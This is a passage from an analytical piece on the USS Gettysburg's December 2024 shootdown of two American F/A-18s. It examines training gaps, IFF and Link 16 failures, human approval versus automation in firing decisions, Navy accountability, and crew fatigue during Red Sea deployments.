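Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Over the whole deployment, Gettysburg and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Before the deployment, the Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group but cut it to two days because it was short of refueling ships on the East Coast.

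A member of the strike group told investigators that the group had no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else, and just had to "move down the list". Longer practice might have exposed the kind of problem that came up in December, such as a cruiser losing count of the carrier's aircraft when their tasks changed mid-flight.

The group had nevertheless passed its checks before deploying. Eyer wrote that Gettysburg completed all required training, but at a level the Navy would have failed in the early 2000s. He said the Navy certified the ship because it had too few cruisers to send another. In the published quotations, investigators were less harsh, but they described both the ship's and the group's watchstanders as lacking proficiency.

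### The people who could have objected

The investigation's most important finding for the decision to fire is that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They did not use what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means telling a superior firmly, and again if necessary, that he is about to make a mistake. Eyer's account suggests where some of that information was:

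| Evidence that the jet was friendly | Who had it | Why it did not stop the shot |
|---|---|---|
| An IFF reply | At least one operator on Gettysburg | Did not speak up when the jet reappeared with a missile's label |
| The jet's radar signals | Another operator on Gettysburg | Reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck |
| Knowledge of which jet it was | People on the carrier | One of them said so on the air-defense circuit but did not persist |
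| A shared radar picture that would have identified the jet | Nobody, because the system was down | The crew had not reported the failure |

The operator who pressed the button was reporting in a normal way, although saying it aloud would have taken perhaps two seconds. He would not have known that the report had reached no one unless he was waiting for somebody to react.

It is harder to judge whether there was enough time. If the captain believed the label, impact could be less than a minute and a half away, so waiting looked very dangerous. In hindsight the crew could have waited as long as it liked, because no missile was coming. The people on the carrier, who were not under the same time pressure, knew that jets were still on their way back and could have told Gettysburg well before anyone there thought they saw a missile.

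Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", saying he could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the watch team. They added that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. Eyer worried that the Navy would single out one captain to avoid awkward questions about everyone else. Vice Admiral Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the investigation, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group.

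### Did human approval fail?

A person had to approve each missile, and Gettysburg's captain approved two against American jets in about a minute. The strike group's staff could have overruled him, since under the Navy's system of "command by negation" a subordinate commander acts unless the admiral objects. Nobody objected in time, and the system treats silence as consent even when the staff is silent only because it has not yet worked out what is happening.

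A defender of the captain would argue that he approved the shots because he had false information. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), makes this easy to miss because it lists the lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion across the group but leaves out the equipment. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, although its account of the night includes a faulty IFF system and aircraft radar. But the investigators listed the defects in IFF and Link 16 among their reasons for faulting the captain, and the Navy later spent a lot of money fixing them.

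Neither explanation works well alone. Investigators found that many people could have prevented the shots, which would have been impossible if all the information had been false. The captain would almost certainly not have fired if he had had accurate information, but most of it was with people who did not get it to him. His approval was a weak separate check because he was looking at the same labels as the people who had made the mistake.

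In his 2026 speech *Status of the Force*, McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, described a shot that went much better. At 3 a.m. on Christmas Eve, two days after Gettysburg's error, the crew of the destroyer USS The Sullivans detected a ballistic missile flying from Yemen toward Israel. The tactical action officer called the captain, who reached the combat information center within thirty seconds. By then the watch had checked the ship's systems and confirmed it had authority to fire. The captain made what McLane called "a final sanity check" and gave the order. The track then disappeared.

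McLane told the story to praise the crew, and it shows that a captain can take part in a decision made in about a minute. But a ballistic missile from Yemen doesn't look like anything friendly. A last look at the screen would not necessarily have saved the two Super Hornets, because the information on it was wrong. Gettysburg's captain needed somebody to ask the carrier whether any of its jets still had to land.

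### Would more automation have helped?

Aegis had an automatic safeguard against this. According to Eyer, the system sends a coded IFF challenge before any missile shot and blocks the shot if the target replies correctly. The jets were equipped to reply. If he is right about the stuck messages, the safeguard failed because the computer treated a reply that had not arrived as no reply.

Engineers could reverse that so the ship cannot fire unless IFF is known to be working. This would have protected both jets, but it would also have left the ship unable to defend itself whenever IFF broke down, which may have been several times a day on Gettysburg.

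Letting the computer decide when to fire could have prevented the error or repeated it, depending on the rule it followed. The hypothetical rule described earlier set a minimum speed of 250 meters per second. A jet slowing down to land would have been below that speed, so the computer would not have fired, although the captain did. But a computer set to fire at any track the crew had labeled a missile would have repeated the captain's error within seconds, and quite possibly fired at the third jet as well. A rule with a lower minimum speed, meant to catch drones, could also have led the computer to fire on the jets.

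Scharre argues that good doctrine would have spared the Iranian airliner in 1988. That argument is weaker for Gettysburg, because it depends on the computer receiving the IFF reply, and Gettysburg's computer may have lost the reply.

More automation could also have made the crew less likely to question what they saw. AP and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) both report that the investigators already thought the watchstanders relied too much on the ship's technology. The watchstanders expected Link 16 and IFF to be working, and interpreted an unidentified track on that assumption.

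The most promising automation would have been more modest and left the decision to the captain. A warning on the display would have alerted the new watch that IFF replies had stopped coming through, and an automatic count of jets that had launched but not landed would have contradicted the belief that everyone was back. The carrier would have had to send that count by a route that did not depend on Link 16, or the count would have failed too.

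### What the Navy has kept secret and what it has changed

The Navy released the Gettysburg report with three others on later mishaps in the same strike group. The Gettysburg report is the most heavily redacted of the four. The Navy blacked out names, many of the conclusions and any punishments. A senior official said the measures ranged from removing people's watch qualifications until they requalified to proceedings under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The official felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world".

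Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he had finished a standard two-year tour. In the Navy, "relieved" can mean either dismissed or replaced in a routine handover, so the word alone doesn't show whether he was punished.

Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and Congress need to know what caused the incident and who was held accountable. The pilot's account of the ejection appeared on social media without permission, and investigators said such leaks happened because the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be correcting the problem.

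By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials said they had worked "aggressively" to fix the IFF software problem, but they were still clearing the wider backlog of faults across the fleet. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center was leading 15 training initiatives. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure lessons from mishaps reach future training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

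McLane's speech a month later covered some of the same weaknesses, though he did not connect them to Gettysburg. He wanted ships to deploy with every sensor working and with spare parts to keep them working. He also wanted crews to be at full strength when their training started, so that fewer people would change places just before a deployment.

Public accounts of these changes give much more detail about software and training on each ship than about time spent with the carrier. If another shortage of refueling ships cuts a ten-day exercise to two days, a cruiser could still arrive with working IFF but a crew that barely knows how the carrier's jets return. The senior official who briefed reporters could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

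## Fatigue over months at sea

Gettysburg's crew fired on the two American jets at 2:25 in the morning, after hours of Houthi attacks. Investigators quoted by Task & Purpose wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors in the combat information center to understand what was happening. Fatigue could easily have been one of them, though many other crews spent far longer under attack than Gettysburg's had.

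### How long the ships stayed

By June 2024 some American ships had been in the area for more than seven months. Destroyers spent six days out of seven near Yemen, within reach of Houthi weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The carrier Eisenhower mostly kept its distance, but according to CBS News' *One U.S. Navy secret weapon in the Red Sea?*, its crew spent almost eight months at sea with one brief port call, in Greece. The sailors had expected to patrol the eastern Mediterranean and visit places like Croatia.

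European frigates came for much shorter periods:

| Ship or group | Length of deployment | Time under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower group | Almost eight months when the carrier started home | Most of it; destroyers near Yemen six days in seven |
| Truman group | Eight months | Six months in the Red Sea |
| Alsace (France) | 71 days | Unpublished |
| Lorraine (France) | Two and a half months | 45 days |

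The Truman figures come from WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), and the Lorraine figures come from Naval News' *French Air Defense FREMM Lorraine concludes Red Sea deployment*.

A French frigate has a crew of well under 200, against about 300 on an American destroyer, so it has fewer qualified people to share the watches. France made up for this by replacing the ship every few months. Languedoc, Alsace and Lorraine followed one another, and a fourth frigate took over at the end of May 2024. But each new crew had to learn what a normal night in the Red Sea looked like, and went home soon after learning it.

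Lorraine's crew spent most of its 45 days under threat waiting. In that time, the Houthis launched more than 50 missiles and 80 drones, about three weapons a day across the whole area. The crew fired on one of them, a drone threatening three ships on the night of 3 May. If three watch teams shared the time equally, each spent 360 hours on watch and had a one-in-three chance of being on duty when the crew fired.

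### Watches, battle stations and the captain's sleep

A warship's crew takes turns on watch. The rotation determines how much time people have for sleep and whether they can sleep at the same hours every day:

| Rotation (hours) | Teams | Watch hours per week | Same hours every day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on, 9 off | 4 | 42 | Yes |
| 5 on, 15 off | 4 | 42 | No |
| 4 on, 8 off | 3 | 56 | Yes |
| 5 on, 10 off | 3 | 56 | No |
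| 6 on, 6 off | 2 | 84 | Yes |
| 7 on, 5 off, 5 on, 7 off | 2 | 84 | Yes |

Sailors also have to fit maintenance, drills, meetings and meals into the hours off watch. In 2017, after two destroyer collisions killed 17 sailors, the US Navy required its surface ships to use watch rotations that follow the body's 24-hour rhythm. The six-and-six rotation repeats daily, but it leaves sailors at most six hours to sleep at a stretch. No navy appears to have published the rotations its combat information centers used in the Red Sea.

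When a captain calls battle stations, everyone aboard goes to an assigned position. This puts the most experienced people at the consoles and has firefighting teams ready, but it also wakes everyone who was asleep. If three alarms in one night each kept the off-watch sailors up for 40 minutes, and they needed another 30 minutes to fall asleep again, they would lose three and a half hours of sleep. A captain who calls the whole crew for every launch therefore has the best team in place that night, but the crew is tired the next day. Many launches, like those during the BBC's night aboard HMS Diamond, don't threaten the ship, so a captain has good reason to leave many alarms to the sailors on watch.

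The captain has no relief, so even one who delegates firing has to decide beforehand which events are worth being woken for.

The aircraft carrier USS Harry S Truman collided with the merchant ship Besiktas-M at 11:45 p.m. on 12 February 2025. According to Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly ‘catastrophic,’ investigation finds*, the carrier's captain had left the bridge at 10:55, planning to sleep until 3 a.m. He later told the officer in charge on the bridge to notify him if another vessel came within 1,000 yards. When he returned, the Besiktas-M was 500 yards away. The officer ordered the rudder hard left, and 15 seconds later the captain ordered it hard right.

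The instruction would probably have failed even if the officer had followed it exactly. At 19 knots, Truman covered 1,000 yards in about 94 seconds, and AP reports that the carrier would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop after halting its engines.

For air defense, the equivalent mistake would be an order to wake the captain for tracks that leave no time to reach the combat information center. The captain of USS The Sullivans got there in 30 seconds. If a captain needs another 30 seconds to understand the screen, that makes a minute in total, which is fast enough for a drone detected at 20 km, 400 seconds away, but too slow for a cruise missile that leaves 28 seconds to decide. So the captain will mostly be woken for drones, which are the hardest tracks to identify, and will have to judge them while still groggy.

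### What researchers have measured

American sailors were short of sleep before the Red Sea campaign began. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed them in 2020. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimates that 67% of officers got five hours of sleep a day or less on their most recent deployment, and only 14% got seven or more. *Navy Readiness* (2023) gives an average of 5.25 hours for the surface force. The Navy's standard is at least 7.5 hours available for sleep, so a ship can meet it even if sailors sleep less than that.

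Activity monitors give better data on sleep. Guzzetti, Matsangas and colleagues (2025), in *The Sleep Regularity Index*, used them to track 218 sailors, who averaged 6.59 hours of sleep a day. But 86% split their sleep into more than one period, and the median stretch lasted about four and a half hours. The index compares whether someone is asleep or awake at the same time on consecutive days. Perfect regularity scores 100 and random sleep scores 0. The median sailor scored 66, which means that their sleep or wakefulness matched from one day to the next about 83% of the time.

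LaGoy, Cahill and colleagues, in *Factors Impacting Sleep Across Deployment in United States Navy Aviation Personnel*, followed 576 people from carriers and air squadrons and found that they slept longer on deployment than in port beforehand, when crews are busy getting ready to leave. About a quarter said that watches, drills or stress disturbed their sleep quite a bit or extremely, and a third said the same of their mattress. A destroyer off Yemen is a harder place to sleep than most carriers, so its crew may not have slept longer at sea than in port. But the study suggests that some crews were already short of sleep when they sailed.

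Short sleep impairs the kind of attention a radar operator needs. *Factors affecting seafarers' fatigue*, a 2025 review of research on merchant crews, reports that seafarers who slept poorly had slower reactions and more lapses of attention while handling cargo. John Cordle, a retired captain who later worked for the Navy on human factors, says the decline can start after as little as 18 hours awake. In *Toward a Navy Fatigue Management Program*, he compares the effect of 24 hours awake to a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

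#### The crews in the Red Sea

The Navy probably measured sailors' sleep during the fighting, but nobody appears to have published the results. Before the Truman group left for the Middle East, researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School gave nearly 100 sleep-tracking rings to each of the crews of The Sullivans, Stout and Jason Dunham, according to the U.S. Navy. Gettysburg was not in the study. Shattuck and Matsangas (2014) provide an older comparison for Jason Dunham in *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance*, having tested its sailors' alertness on two watch rotations. In June 2026 the team was still analyzing and writing up a three-year study of sailors' sleep and well-being, according to the CV of Shattuck (2026), who designed it.

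A second project covered 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers that deployed in 2024 and 2025. In *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, Markwald, Roma and colleagues found that symptoms of anxiety increased over the deployments, which lasted five months for one group of ships and eleven for the other. They don't say where the ships were, although one captain mentioned "high threat transits".

The data also have large gaps. Only 27% of the sailors provided data for more than three quarters of the nights, and 34% did so for less than a quarter. Some reports had no data for periods when the ship lacked an internet connection. If captains restricted connections when an attack seemed likely, those gaps may include the nights that would be most useful to study.

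### Missing a threat and approving too easily

Fatigue could affect authorization in two opposite ways. A tired watchstander might notice a real missile late, especially after weeks when almost nothing happened. In the earlier cruise missile example, the crew had 28 seconds to decide and still keep a second shot. Taking 20 seconds to notice the new track would leave them 8. Even an operator who is awake could lose that time by looking at another part of the screen, or after dismissing a hundred lines of sand clutter that week.

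A crew could also start approving shots out of habit. If its last 50 alarms were all real, the tactical action officer will naturally expect the next one to be real too. But even if 2% of alarms are false, a crew has a 36% chance of seeing 50 real ones in a row (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). And if most of those 50 were ballistic missiles, that record is little help in judging a slow track approaching on a night when friendly jets are landing.

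Rear Admiral Hakimzadeh, who later oversaw the Gettysburg investigation, commanded a carrier group in the Red Sea in 2024. He told Osborn, in *Red Sea Doctrine*, that people are more "uptight" the first few times they deal with a threat, and that it is "amazing how humans can normalize things". He meant this as a strength, and it largely is, because a calm officer probably reads the screen better than a frightened one. But investigators of Truman's mishaps found that intense combat operations had "led to a numbness among the crew" in some parts of the ship, according to WTKR's *$164M lost due to incidents during USS Harry S. Truman's latest deployment*.

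Sleep-deprived crews are probably more likely to approve a label out of habit, since checking it takes more effort than accepting it. No published study has tested this on crews in the Red Sea.

### Was Gettysburg's crew tired?

The dates rule out fatigue from months in the Red Sea as a cause of the shootdown. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Truman arrived there ten days before the shootdown and Gettysburg followed four days later, on 18 December. These figures conflict, since ten days before 21 December (the date in universal time) is the 11th, and four days after that is the 15th. Fabey's *Aircraft carrier Truman collides with merchant vessel in Mediterranean Sea* reports that the carrier entered Central Command's area on 14 December, which makes the four-day gap correct. That date also agrees with the investigators' figure of "about a week", reported in Fabey's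 *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*.

The cruiser Gettysburg had been back for three days and the carrier for about seven, so months of Houthi attacks could not have worn down the cruiser's crew. But the group had been deployed since September, and ordinary deployments leave many sailors short of sleep.

There is better evidence of fatigue on the night itself. WVTF reports that investigators named fatigue as a factor in the shootdown and that some of Gettysburg's watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. Anyone who got up at 7 a.m. would have been awake for over 19 hours when the ship fired its first missile, past the point at which Cordle expects performance to suffer. But a new watch was just taking over, and its members may have slept beforehand. The published accounts don't identify the watchstanders who had been on duty that long or show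 how long the captain had been awake.

A well-rested captain would still have had the same false information. Fatigue better explains why several people who had the right information mentioned it only once or not at all, though well-rested people also hesitate to contradict a captain. Fatigue may well have contributed to the error, but the equipment faults and the lack of practice with the carrier are enough to explain it.

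### Truman's other mishaps

*Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) describes four Navy investigations, including Gettysburg's, as evidence that the fighting took a toll on ships and people. The other three concerned the carrier itself:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What the Navy mainly blamed | Signs of strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Collision with Besiktas-M off Egypt | The bridge team, the navigator and the captain | Very little sleep; pressure to keep to the schedule |
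| 28 April | A jet rolled out of the hangar during a turn to avoid a ballistic missile | Brake failure, then poor communication | Combat flights had displaced regular deck cleaning |
| 6 May | An arresting cable failed and a landing jet went into the sea | A faulty part of the arresting gear, with poor maintenance and training | Tired sailors cut corners; too few people |

The most detailed evidence about sleep concerns the Truman's collision. Some deck watchstanders told investigators they slept two to four hours a day, in two parts, while working six hours on and six off. Others said they had to choose between meals and sleep, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* (2025). Investigators thought the sailors who claimed five to seven hours of sleep were overstating it. The rotation meant 84 hours of watch a week, against 56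 in the Navy's staffing model. Investigators called this an excess of 150%, but 84 is 150% of 56, an excess of 50%.

Some watchstanders were worried about the Truman's speed, but none told the officer in charge, the navigator or the captain. Investigators found the same failure to speak up in the Gettysburg case. However, the collision happened in the Mediterranean, and gCaptain's *Aircraft Carrier USS Harry S Truman Involved in Collision with Merchant Vessel* dates the carrier's port visit in Greece to 6 February, less than a week before the collision. The carrier's own watch rotation and late schedule explain the lack of sleep more directly than Houthi missiles do.

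Cordle has also pointed to the time of day. Truman's collision and a 2024 collision between two landing craft off Florida both happened between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to Military Times' *Starlink, Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025). This is weak evidence by itself, because those hours make up a third of the day and two mishaps would both fall within them by chance one time in nine.

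The spring mishaps were more closely connected to combat. Captain Christopher Hill told investigators that the crew had been flying nearly every day since 15 March. On 28 April, the deck under the jet was dirtier and more slippery than usual because crews had missed the scrubs they normally did every ten days. The bridge also turned the ship without warning the sailors who were moving the jet. For the loss on 6 May, investigators wrote that "fatigue was contributory to the crew cutting corners on maintenance". Sailors were tired after switching from day to night shifts.

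None of these three mishaps involved a decision to fire, but they show sailors on one carrier sleeping too little, skipping steps and not speaking up, which would also weaken the checks made before firing. However, the people who maintain arresting gear don't stand watch in a destroyer's combat information center, and no public record shows the group's ships firing on another friendly aircraft that spring.

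### Gaining skill while losing sleep

Commanders mostly said their crews improved with experience, as Commander Robertson said of Carney's. USS Mason's captain told the Australian Naval Institute that his crew sent other ships reports on its engagements so that their crews wouldn't have to learn the same lessons themselves.

By the sixth month, an officer may recognize a ballistic missile faster than in the first but also be less alert, and so less likely to question an odd drone track. Commanders would notice the improvement whenever a shot went well, but they might not notice the drop in alertness until something unusual happened. The Navy could test this by comparing engagement recordings with sleep data from the same ships. Markwald and colleagues list linking sleep and operational data among their next steps.

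### Rest, morale and medical support

One destroyer captain in Markwald and colleagues' project cleared the ship's schedule for two days before and two days after each high-threat transit so the crew could rest and prepare. Other captains added rest periods or quiet hours, or changed the watch rotation and then used the ring data to confirm that people slept more. Clearing four days works for a single passage through Bab el-Mandeb but not for a destroyer that spends six days a week off Yemen, where the only lasting remedies are enough people to share the watches or another ship to take over. GAO found in 2023 that many ships were short of crew and that heavy workloads added to sailors' fatigue.

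Aboard Eisenhower, Captain Hill treated morale as part of fighting well. The ship put on events and provided Wi-Fi for calls home, and Hill made a point of telling individual sailors how important their jobs were. He told CBS that it was working. Hill was also Truman's captain when that carrier lost two jets in the spring of 2025, though he had taken over in the middle of its deployment. A captain's attention to morale evidently can't make up for missed sleep and maintenance. Wi-Fi can also keep people awake, and some of the destroyer captains adjusted when it was available in the sleeping quarters.

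Sailors in the ring study on the Truman group's destroyers received eye masks, ear plugs and a card with sleep advice. Less is public about medical and psychological care on board. War on the Rocks argues that sailors need much more help with stress before deployment, because problems that begin at home tend to get worse at sea, and that this help is still hard to find in home ports.

For years, responsibility for managing fatigue was split among different parts of the Navy. Cordle wrote in 2026 that the service still had no overall program, although it had just put its Office of Warfighting Advantage in charge. The rings were of limited use to captains during a deployment because captains received only a summary for groups of sailors every two weeks. Some wanted daily data and the names of individuals. One said they would change the watch list before a difficult maneuver if the best helmsman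 had been sleeping badly. A captain could also replace a tired tactical action officer before a night when an attack seemed likely, as long as another qualified officer aboard had slept.
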